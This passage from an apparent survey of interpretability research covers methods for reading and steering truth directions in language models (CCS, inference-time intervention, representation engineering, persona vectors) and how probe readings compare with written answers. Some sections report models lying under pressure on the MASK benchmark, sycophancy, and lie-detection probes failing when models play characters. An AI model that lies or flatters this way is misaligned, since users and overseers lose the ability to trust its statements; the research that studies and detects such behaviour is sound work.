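For a pair with p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3, the consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09. Both losses are necessary because a probe that gives 0.5 to every statement has zero consistency loss, and one that gives 0 to every statement has zero confidence loss.

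The fitted probe now has two estimates of the probability of Yes, namely p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. CCS averages them:

P(Yes) = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] = ½(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75.

It is still unclear whether 0.75 favours Yes or No. Swapping the two values, so that p⁺ = 0.3 and p⁻ = 0.8, would leave both losses unchanged but give an average of 0.25. Training therefore can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test questions and reported the one with the higher accuracy, which uses the labels, but only to make one binary choice. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the "true" end without labels, since "A and B" is true only when both parts are.

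Even if CCS had found the truth direction, the 0.75 would not necessarily be a credence. The right probabilities for heads and tails on a fair coin are 0.5 and 0.5, which have a confidence loss of 0.25, while probabilities of 1 and 0 have no loss. The method therefore favors certainty even when the evidence doesn't support it. The losses also push probabilities slightly too low. If p⁺ is 0.8, the consistent p⁻ of 0.2 gives a total loss of 0.04, but a p⁻ of 0.1 gives only 0.02. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, corrected this bias with a symmetrical version of the loss.

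### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics, common sense and questions about a passage. They compared it with zero-shot answers, which the model gives without worked examples in the prompt. They calibrated these answers by moving the threshold between the two options until the model chose each half the time. A supervised probe fitted to labelled activations served as a ceiling. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five models. The averages leave out the sixth, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

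| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS was four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers, without using labels to fit the probe. Most of the gain came from T5, and without it the gain would be about two points. CCS was also less sensitive to wording, with a standard deviation in accuracy across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers. These models are now old, and the baseline was an ordinary task prompt, so the result doesn't show that CCS is better than an expert answer.

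The researchers then tried to make the models answer wrongly by putting a series of incorrectly answered questions before each new one. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so its activations still seemed to separate true from false. UnifiedQA may have been imitating the false answers, or the prefix may have lowered its accuracy simply because it was unusual input. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, which supports the second explanation.

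The result also depended on which part of UnifiedQA the activations came from. CCS accuracy was stable in the encoder, which processes the question, but in the decoder, which produces the answer, it fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent. That drop was nearly as large as the one in the accuracy of the written answers. An internal reading taken close to the output can evidently become less accurate when the output does.

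A much simpler method averaged 70.1 percent accuracy, only 1.1 points below CCS. It takes the difference between the normalised activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, known as the top principal component. Most of CCS's accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs and the normalisation, and the two losses add little. In the later comparison by Bürger and colleagues, CCS scored 84.8 percent on unseen topics and 73 percent on the role-played lies. Both scores were below those of the supervised methods and varied much more between runs.

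### Other features that satisfy the losses

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a network besides truth would be consistent across opposite answers. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the losses themselves don't favour truth at all. Take any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has more than ten words. Then set

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Either h or 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence loss is also 0. The average is ½[h + h] = h. A probe that measured only the length of the question would therefore have zero loss and answer Yes to every long question.

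Their second theorem covers probes with less extreme values. From any probe and any set of answers, we can build a new probe by replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ wherever the original probe disagrees with those answers. For example, the pair 0.8 and 0.3 becomes 0.2 and 0.7, and P(Yes) falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The new probe scores exactly the same as the old one on the symmetrical version of the loss.

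These proofs concern what the losses allow. But a linear probe can't represent every rule, and training might still tend to find truth if truth is the most prominent feature in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether training could find other features instead.

The first experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The contrast pairs ended in "positive" and "negative", and with ordinary prompts the unsupervised methods classified the reviews accurately. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. The principal-component method now sorted the questions by the added word, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

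CCS can pick up a word even when it appears in both halves of a contrast pair. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains this by supposing that the network also represents combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". For example, suppose that in some direction the gap between the two halves of a pair is 3 for every Banana question and 1 for every Shed question. Normalisation subtracts the overall average gap of 2, which leaves +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed. A probe along this direction gives confident, opposite values within each pair, so it satisfies both losses without using the review.

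The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. When the model had to give its own view, CCS and the other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion, and the review had little effect on their predictions. In an instruction-tuned version of T5, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

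This result matters most for a model of many authors, because a simulated author's opinions can be as consistent as the truth. If Alice thinks that a review is positive, she also thinks that it isn't negative. But Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probe may detect only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the text, which requires no representation of her beliefs.

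The researchers avoided such matching words in a third experiment, on topic classification. In the prompt, Alice answered the example questions correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not include her answer to the final question. On company questions, nearly half of the CCS probes matched the answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. This is better evidence that CCS can find a character's point of view, but it is less secure than the Banana result because the principal-component method still scored well on companies, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

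The Professor Smith prompt from Lin and colleagues also affected the internal reading. When Farquhar and colleagues put it before TruthfulQA questions, the unsupervised methods became more accurate on Chinchilla. A prompt that kept the instructions to answer literally but left out the professor had much the same effect. The differences between prompts were less systematic in other models. Farquhar and colleagues consider this sensitivity a failure, because a method that detected knowledge should not depend on such instructions. But Burns and colleagues had already conceded that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether its input is true. The instructions may have caused the model to do so. Either way, the researcher has to choose a prompt for the internal reading too.

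Laurito and colleagues offer a partial fix. They average the two activations in each contrast pair, which cancels most of what distinguishes Yes from No, and group pairs with similar averages. They then normalise each group separately. In the illustration above, this would subtract the average gap of 3 from the Banana questions and the average gap of 1 from the Shed questions, so the added word would no longer matter. On Mistral-7B, with random words in the prompts, this fix raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of the principal-component method from 0.51 to 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a supervised probe. It deals with distractions such as Banana, but Laurito and colleagues state that it doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge it is simulating.

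Farquhar and colleagues doubt that truth-like features are few enough for a researcher to list them all and pick out the model's own view, an idea they attribute to Burns. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs could pass a consistency test. Adding further logical conditions would not remove them, because a simulated person can be logical and wrong. The supervised probe continued to work well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about truth, but CCS had no way to tell it apart from everything else.

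### A true statement or a truthful speaker

Labels rule out Banana and Alice, but they may not rule out a more general kind of author. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that reliable writers form a recognisable cluster. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, share a formal style and many beliefs. A network that represents this cluster, called a truthful persona, can predict that a member will be right about a new subject. A truth direction might then represent whether a truthful speaker is talking rather than whether the statement is true. The two go together often enough in ordinary text that a probe could detect the first instead of the second.

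In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show how training could produce such a direction. They trained a one-layer toy network on text that grouped true statements with true ones and false statements with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false along a line. This helped it predict the text that followed because it could recognise a reliable passage, so the result fits either interpretation of the direction.

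Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of a truthful persona in Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. They fitted probes to its activations as it processed TruthfulQA questions, before it answered, to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The best layer gave an F1 score of about 65 percent, better than chance. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that it finds.) Unlike the truth probes of Marks and Tegmark, these probes have no answer to evaluate yet, so they can only use something in the question, such as its style or a false assumption. The result shows that the model's activations carry information about how reliable the next speaker will be.

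Training Alpaca further on true answers also improved its answers to unrelated questions. Human judges rated 58.0 percent of its answers to 164 test questions as truthful, up from 31.7 percent before the training. Training on false answers reduced the share to 6.7 percent. A model can't learn about the climate from a fact about blood types, so Joshi and colleagues infer that the training changed which kind of speaker the model imitated. Part of the gain could instead come from a habit of answering "no", which is often the right answer on TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54.2 to 59.4 percent, which is within the margin of error.

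For a controlled test, the researchers invented authors who wrote arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a truthful author would write 5 as the result for 3 and 2, and an untruthful author would write 1. Every equation began with its author's name.

The researchers trained a small network on each of two kinds of data. In the first, authors A and B used the true meaning of every operator at least 80 percent of the time, and authors C and D did so at most 20 percent of the time, so the truthful authors formed a cluster. In the second, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, and no author was reliable in general. The researchers then fitted probes to the activations at the equals sign to predict whether the network's answer would be truthful. They fitted the probes on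 half of the operators and tested them on the other half.

The probes generalised better when the truthful authors formed a cluster, whether there were 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators. Without a cluster, the results varied much more from run to run. The reason is fairly clear from the design. If A and B are truthful about everything, a probe can do well on new operators just by detecting their names, without using the numbers in the equation. The experiment therefore shows that a direction can predict truthfulness on unfamiliar material while representing only who is speaking. It doesn't show that the directions in large models are like this, since real text rarely identifies its author so clearly and truthful people disagree about many things.

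The network itself generalised in the same way. In another version, the researchers left one operator out of the training equations for four of the authors. When the data contained a truthful cluster, the network completed that operator's equations correctly for the most truthful of the four and incorrectly for the least truthful. Without the cluster, it mostly gave false answers even for the most truthful author, apparently because it copied another author with similar beliefs who was wrong about this operator.

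To tell the two interpretations apart in a large model, researchers need cases where an unreliable speaker says something true or a reliable speaker says something false. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many of the eight lie-detection probes they tested failed when models played characters with false beliefs.

Another result from the arithmetic networks suggests that an internal reading need not follow the speaker. Joshi and colleagues trained one probe to recover the true answer to an equation from the activations at the equals sign, and another to recover the false answer. The first was right 92 to 100 percent of the time and the second 79 to 96 percent, depending on the author. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48 percent. The network seems to compute both answers and then output the one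 that fits the author, so the true answer is available even when the network is predicting an untruthful author. But in this artificial world, the true answer differs from the false one only in which authors tend to give it.

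## Changing answers by intervening on a truth direction

A probe can recover the true answer from a network that outputs the false one, as in the arithmetic networks of Joshi and colleagues, but this doesn't show that the network uses the direction the probe reads. To test this, researchers change the activations along the direction while the model is writing and check whether its answers change. Li and colleagues (2023) did this for truthfulness in *Inference-Time Intervention*, and the method is usually called ITI.

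### How inference-time intervention works

Every layer of a language model contains a set of attention heads. They work in parallel, and each one collects information from earlier tokens and produces its own short list of numbers. LLaMA-7B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 in all, and each head produces 128 numbers. The procedure has five steps:

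1. Join TruthfulQA questions to true and false answers, run the model on each pair, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Fit a separate linear probe to each head and measure its accuracy on pairs held back from the fitting.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, find the direction θ that runs from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones. Also find σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
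5. While the model writes a new answer, add α × σ × θ to the output of each kept head, at every token.

In symbols, if x is the activation entering a layer and z_h is the ordinary output of head h, the attention step becomes

x_new = x + Σ over heads of Q_h (z_h + α·σ_h·θ_h),

where the matrix Q_h converts the head's short list back to the full length of x. For the heads that the researcher did not keep, the added term is zero. As an invented example with two numbers per head, let θ = (0.6, 0.8), σ = 0.5 and α = 15. The shift is then 7.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.5, 6), and an output of (1, 2) becomes (5.5, 8).

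The researcher has to choose the strength α and the number of heads K. If either is too small, the answers hardly change. As α grows, answers become more truthful but less helpful. A larger K brings in heads whose probes do little better than chance, and shifting those mostly disturbs the text. Li and colleagues used 48 heads and α = 15 for LLaMA-7B. This shifts each chosen head's activation by 15 standard deviations, much further than ordinary text would, so the model may behave under ITI in ways it never does when it runs normally.

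### Results on the models of 2023

ITI started from a gap between how accurately probes of LLaMA-7B could tell true answers from false ones and how often the model's written answers were true. The paper puts this gap at about 40 percentage points. A summary that Li and colleagues posted online compares more than 83 percent accuracy for the best probes with 30 percent for the model's written answers. Both comparisons involve different tasks, since the probe only has to judge whether a given answer is true, which guessing would get right about half the time, while the model has to produce a true answer. The measured accuracy of the best of 1,024 probes will also tend to be slightly too high.

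The researchers compared ITI with few-shot prompting, which puts a sample of TruthfulQA questions and true answers before the new question. This is a form of persona conditioning, since the examples portray a speaker who avoids common myths. Two fine-tuned models judged whether each written answer was true and informative, and the combined score is the product of the two rates. The last column gives the percentage of questions on which LLaMA-7B assigned the correct answer the highest likelihood among several fixed options.

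| Method | True | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| ITI | 49.1 | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompting with ITI | 53.5 | 51.4 | 32.5 |

Prompting and intervention produced almost the same share of true answers, but prompting did better on the combined score. Dividing that score by the share of true answers gives an informativeness of about 97 percent without ITI and 89 percent with it, so part of ITI's gain came from less informative answers. ITI also barely changed the multiple-choice result, which should have risen if ITI had made the model favour true claims in general.

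Adding ITI to the prompt raised the combined score by only 1.9 points, compared with 13 points for ITI alone. The two methods may do much the same thing, or a model of this size may not have been able to answer many more questions correctly.

ITI worked better on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, where it raised the combined score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent with little loss of informativeness. Finding the directions took only a few hundred labelled examples.

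### Tests on newer models

Later researchers have repeated the experiment on models from 2024 and 2025, mostly small ones whose activations anyone can inspect. The gains in truthfulness hold up, but the side effects vary. *REAL* (2025) selects the heads by a different method and then applies ITI as usual. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, truthfulness rose from 57.5 to 80.6 percent and informativeness from 25.8 to 39.8 percent. This is better evidence that the model wasn't just becoming more cautious, because more cautious answers should have been less informative. But the initial informativeness is oddly low for a chat model, which suggests that the judge (GPT-5 mini) was strict, so these figures aren't comparable with the 2023 ones.

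In an essay on a personal website, Nguyen reports the opposite problem with Gemma-3-4B-IT. ITI made the model more truthful on multiple-choice questions but caused it to abstain heavily when writing its own answers. The essay has had no formal review, but its result fits the criticism in *Steering When Necessary* (2025) that ITI applies the same strength to every answer and can turn correct ones into incorrect ones. That paper's method checks the answer as the model writes it, intervenes only when necessary, and scores higher on TruthfulQA.

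Steering apparently does not have to make answers less informative. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) replaces the fixed shift with one calculated using control theory, the mathematics of guiding a system to a target. On Llama-3-8B, this method raised the combined score by about 17 percent while keeping informativeness above 96 percent. Competing methods with similar scores lost informativeness.

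### An honesty direction made from two personas

ITI gets its directions from labelled answers, but in *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) got one from instructions. They told a chat model to pretend to be "an honest person making statements about the world", or a dishonest one, and followed each instruction with the same true statement. They recorded the activations at each token of the statement under the two instructions, subtracted one set from the other, and took the top principal component of the differences as the honesty direction.

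The statement was the same in both runs, so the difference between them can't come from whether it is true and must come from the description of the speaker. This internal method is therefore persona conditioning carried out inside the network. The researcher prompts the model with two speaker descriptions and takes the difference between the resulting activations. The direction classified more than 90 percent of new examples correctly, but the task was to identify which speaker instruction the model had received.

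Its scores outside that task are also mixed. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector from the direction and tested it on a story about a student who lies about a grade. The detector reacted to the lie, but it also reacted to a phrase about whether a high grade would raise suspicion, which was not false, so it seems to respond partly to the subject of lying.

When asked for a fact about the world, one model correctly described Mount Everest as the highest mountain. After the researchers subtracted the truth direction from its activations, it placed the highest mountain in the United States. Adding the direction made a model tell the truth even when the prompt told it to lie.

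For TruthfulQA, they contrasted the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer" and compared several ways of using the difference. A reading vector is one fixed direction, extracted from unrelated instructions to keep test questions out of it. A contrast vector is calculated for each input by running the model under both instructions, which takes more than three times the computation. LoRRA trains a small add-on to reproduce the effect of contrast vectors with almost no extra computation. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy for two sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat.

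| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

Zou and colleagues also report that prompting the models to be more truthful did not raise their accuracy. One possible reason the vector works anyway is that most of the contrast comes from the untruthful instruction. Suppose that some activation is 1.1 with a plain prompt, 1.2 with the truthful one and 0.4 with the untruthful one. The truthful prompt raises it by only 0.1. The contrast is 0.8, and adding a quarter of it, the strength that the researchers used, gives 1.3. They repeated this at every third layer over most of the network, so the total change is much larger than the prompt can produce. If this is right, the intervention moves the model further from a liar it was hardly imitating and toward a more extreme version of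 the truthful speaker.

They conclude that the models' low scores come largely from dishonesty, meaning that the models gave answers they internally represented as false. The results support only the weaker claim that the models could rank the answers better than they normally do. A model predicting a mistaken speaker's answers would show the same gap without lying.

Newer tests of honesty compare a model's statements with its own earlier ones. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first asks a model neutrally about a fact and then pressures it to say something false, for example by giving it the role of a spokesperson. It also compares a system message asking for honest and truthful replies with LoRRA, an intervention again built from honest and dishonest prompts. Both made the models more honest but did not stop them from lying completely.

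*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B answered honestly 53.6 percent of the time on the same benchmark without intervention. Three methods of shifting its activations along an honesty direction raised this to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent. The gains were largest on facts that the model had learned or that the prompt supplied, and smaller on prompts that encouraged it to invent statistics. According to a related post, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, the direction is the weight vector of a logistic regression fitted to honest and dishonest responses. Two of the methods use the classifier's boundary to select which tokens to shift. One of these had the highest score of the three and the other had the lowest, so selecting tokens did not reliably improve honesty.

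A model that is honest in this sense can still be wrong, because the benchmark treats the model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief. If that answer is a common myth, a model that repeats it under pressure counts as honest.

### What a successful intervention proves

If a researcher changes only the activations along a direction and the model's answers change, the direction affects the answers. A probe can't establish this, because it may detect information that the rest of the network doesn't use. This matters for credence because many philosophers hold that a state must be used to count as a belief, and intervention is the most direct test of use.

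What the direction represents is harder to determine. ITI adds the same shift to a head whether the question is about knuckles or aspartame, so the shift can't contain the fact that either answer requires. When a false answer turns into a true one, the fact must already be elsewhere in the network, and the shift makes the network use it. A contrast vector varies with the question, so it could encode facts, but it might equally encode how each speaker usually talks about the subject.

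A fixed shift, like an expert prompt, could work by giving more weight to knowledgeable speakers in the mixture, without changing what any of them would say. It could also just make the model decline or hedge more often.

Counting factual flips helps to separate these possibilities. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions truthfully. One intervention changes 20 of the false answers to "I have no comment", while another instead makes 20 of them correct. TruthfulQA's truth score is 50 in both cases, but the first intervention produced no factual flips. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable test on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, in which an intervention succeeds only if it replaces an incorrect answer with the expected one. The researcher should also count correct answers that become incorrect, since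 an intervention that changed answers at random would produce some flips in each direction.

Persona vectors, which are directions taken from descriptions of characters, show how much a change of speaker can alter a model's responses. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that they reduced sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, about as well as a direction fitted specifically for that purpose. With the Skeptic vector applied, a Qwen model replied "I must respectfully disagree" to both an opinion and a false factual claim. On the opinion, its answer in a forced choice stayed the same, so only the phrasing had changed. With either the Skeptic or the Judge vector, the model gave the correct fact on all 16 test claims, but it also did so unmodified, so the test could not show any improvement in accuracy. It would be more useful to compare persona vectors with a truth direction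 on questions that the model gets wrong. If a persona vector of equal size corrected as many answers as the truth direction did, there would be little reason to think that the truth direction represents anything more than a kind of speaker.

Random directions of the same size are an easier control. If adding them also improved the score, the benefit would come from disturbing the model rather than from truth. Li and colleagues found that random directions made almost no difference, and that the difference of means worked much better than the probes' own weights. The choice of direction therefore matters, but this control can't distinguish truth from caution or persona, because a caution direction could also outperform random ones.

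Tests on other benchmarks can be more informative. ITI directions from TruthfulQA gave small gains on three other sets of questions, and in *REAL*, heads chosen on TruthfulQA also helped with questions that require several steps of reasoning. A habit of denying myths does not easily explain these results. But general tests of knowledge can still miss damage to abilities close to the one being targeted. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examined interventions that make a model follow a supplied document when it contradicts what the model learned in training. Most of them only slightly lowered scores on MMLU or school mathematics, and the models answered as well as before when there was no document. But when the supplied document was a distracting one, accuracy fell significantly with every method. The interventions had made the models rely more on documents, whether or not they were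 relevant.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) comes closest to testing facts directly. The researchers separated a truth direction shared across several domains from directions specific to each domain, then shifted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each. They measured the gap between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Most of the specific directions widened the gap, but the general one narrowed it, which the researchers suggest is because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. Since SimpleQA tests knowledge and doesn't focus on myths, the gains from specific directions are fairly good evidence that an intervention can affect facts as well as tone. The effects were also larger where the model was already more confident, which fits the idea that a shift can bring out information the model already has but can't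 add any.

Removing a direction tests whether the network depends on it. Zou and colleagues did this for utility (how pleasant a described situation is). One direction, taken from a difference between prompts, predicted utility well, and shifting activations along it changed what the model wrote. Removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, so the network evidently had another way to judge the situations. The direction found by logistic regression was the most accurate predictor, but shifting activations along it changed almost nothing. A probe can therefore be accurate without giving the researcher any control over the answers, so a failed intervention is only weak evidence that the probe was measuring the wrong thing.

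## Measuring how far the answer and the internal reading differ

CCS was four percentage points more accurate on average than the plain answers of five older models, and the probes behind ITI seemed about 40 points more accurate than LLaMA-7B's written answers. Neither figure measures how an internal reading compares with an expert answer, because both studies used ordinary answers as the baseline. The gap also depends on the tasks set for the reading and the answer, and on how many labels each got.

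### Rules for a fair comparison

Both readings should cover the same questions and the same candidate answers. If a probe scores "Paris" and "Lyon" as the capital of France, the researcher should also read the model's output scores for "Paris" and "Lyon", rather than have it write an answer. Otherwise the probe would have the easier task, as it did in the ITI comparison.

Written text also discards information. For a yes-or-no question, the researcher should record the answer margin, which is the difference between the model's output scores for the two words:

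m = score(Yes) − score(No).

The normalised probability of Yes is then 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). In the earlier example, where Yes had 0.30 and No had 0.10, the margin is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the model always writes the higher-scoring word, margins of 0.1 and 10 both produce "Yes", so anyone who records only the word can't tell them apart.

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA3-8B on questions about entities in DBpedia, a database of general facts. The model's most probable token matched the correct answer on 17.2 percent of questions, and at least one of its five most probable tokens did so on 57.9 percent. A token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive letters with the answer, so some matches were probably accidental, and the model doesn't favour an answer it ranks fifth. The prompts also allowed the reply "unsure", just as Professor Smith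 may reply "I have no comment". Blocking that reply raised LLaMA3-70B's accuracy on the best-known entities from 11.2 to 23.0 percent. A prompt that encourages caution may therefore hide correct answers that appear in the output scores.

The answer and the internal reading should come from the same prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes fitted to bare statements often did much worse on factual statements when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. A researcher who compares such a probe's reading with an answer given under instructions is partly measuring the effect of the instructions.

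Labels can also make the comparison unfair, though less obviously, because a probe usually learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples while the model answers without any. The researcher can correct this by using the same labels to choose among expert prompts, write worked examples, fit a threshold for the answer margin, or fine-tune the model before questioning it.

The test questions should come from topics the probe was not trained on. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes separated human from AI writing almost perfectly within a set of newspaper articles. But when Laubrock applied the newspaper probes of two Gemma 3 models to short chat messages, the probes' median sensitivity corresponded to an AUROC of about 0.37. The features that marked AI writing in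 the newspaper articles tended to mark human writing in the chats.

The same study shows why a comparison needs a baseline that uses only the text. A classifier that counted words and word pairs did at least as well as the probes, so the probes' success is weak evidence of what the models had worked out. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a similar problem when models wrote their own conclusions from a set of premises. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The model tended to fail by writing fragments, which were visibly wrong.

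Finally, the comparison needs an expert prompt, because a probe that beats the plain answer may not beat the expert answer. The main studies of the gap don't include one. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template for each experiment and thought better ones would probably change their results. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, told their models to answer with the correct entity and nothing else. They did not optimise this instruction, and they say a carefully written one might do significantly better. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options, but not the speaker. Laubrock's system messages named a task, as in "You evaluate statements", but did not describe anyone truthful or expert. Some of the intervention studies tested truthful prompts, but they compared them with altered answers and not with a probe's readings.

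### A worked example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a researcher follows these rules on 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets the following invented results:

| | Probe right | Probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert answer right | 700 | 60 | 760 |
| Expert answer wrong | 110 | 130 | 240 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

The expert answer is right on 700 + 60 = 760 questions, or 76 percent, and the probe is right on 700 + 110 = 810, or 81 percent. They disagree on 60 + 110 = 170 questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would be right on 700 + 60 + 110 = 870 questions, or 87 percent. No way of choosing between them can do better, because both give the same wrong answer on the other 130 questions.

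The difference in accuracy comes entirely from the disagreements. The 830 questions on which the two readings agree add the same amount to both scores and cancel out, leaving (110 − 60) / 1,000, or 5 percentage points. The standard error depends mostly on the disagreements as well. It is about √170 / 1,000, or 1.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. (If the questions come in groups on the same subject, the true uncertainty is larger.)

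The two accuracies alone would not show most of this. Suppose the counts were 760 for both right, none for the expert answer only, 50 for the probe only and 190 for neither. The accuracies would still be 76 percent for the expert answer and 81 percent for the probe, but the best combination would also score 81 percent, because the probe would contain all the information in the expert answer and a little more. With counts of 630, 130, 180 and 60, the accuracies would again be the same, but a perfect combination would reach 94 percent, because each reading would contain a good deal of information that the other lacks.

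The table also shows how much shared errors reduce the accuracy of answers on which the two readings agree. If their errors were independent, both readings would be right on 0.76 × 0.81, or about 62 percent of questions, and both would be wrong on 0.24 × 0.19, or about 5 percent. An answer they agreed on would be right 93 percent of the time. In the table, the agreed answer is right on only 700 of 830 questions, or 84 percent.

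Some of the 110 questions in the probe-only cell may also be there by luck, so they can't all be counted as facts that the network holds but the simulated expert does not state. If both readings are random guesses on some yes-or-no questions, about a quarter of those questions will land in each cell. Luck could account for up to 60 of the 110, with a similar number of lucky guesses in the answer-only cell. To separate guesses from knowledge, the researcher has to check how confident each reading was.

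### Confabulation, deception and heterogeneity

Liu and colleagues sorted disagreements by confidence in 2023. They distinguished three patterns:

- Confabulation: the model gives a confident wrong answer, while the probe is unsure.
- Deception: the model gives a confident wrong answer, while the probe is confidently right.
- Heterogeneity: the model's answers are better on some kinds of question and the probe is better on others.

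They use "deception" only because earlier papers had done so, and don't claim that the models intended to mislead anyone.

The two models were GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now very old. The questions came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine), SciQ (school science) and CREAK (crowdsourced true and false claims). The ensemble in the last column is a weighted average of the two probabilities, λ × probe + (1 − λ) × answer, with λ chosen on 500 separate questions. All figures are accuracies in percent, and a dash means averaging did not improve on the probe.

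| Questions | Model | Model's answer | Probe | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate than the model in every row, but on BoolQ and SciQ the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Confident contradictions were rare on those two sets. Averaging the two gained GPT-J another 1.9 points on SciQ, so the model's answers must have used some information that the linear probe missed. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there.

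Much of the probe's lead also seems to come from the labels it was trained on. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correctly answered questions and then queried it directly, it scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. This is the closest the study comes to an equal comparison, though not an exact one, because fine-tuning changes the whole network and fitting a linear probe does not.

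### Hidden knowledge and the 40 percent gap

Confidence categories need a cut-off between sure and unsure. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this by defining knowledge through ranking. For one question, they take every pair made up of a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one, and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use its activations. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

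One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. The candidates include two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma-2-9B's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. When the researchers showed the model each candidate and asked whether it was correct, the probability of "correct" gave a K of 0.625. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

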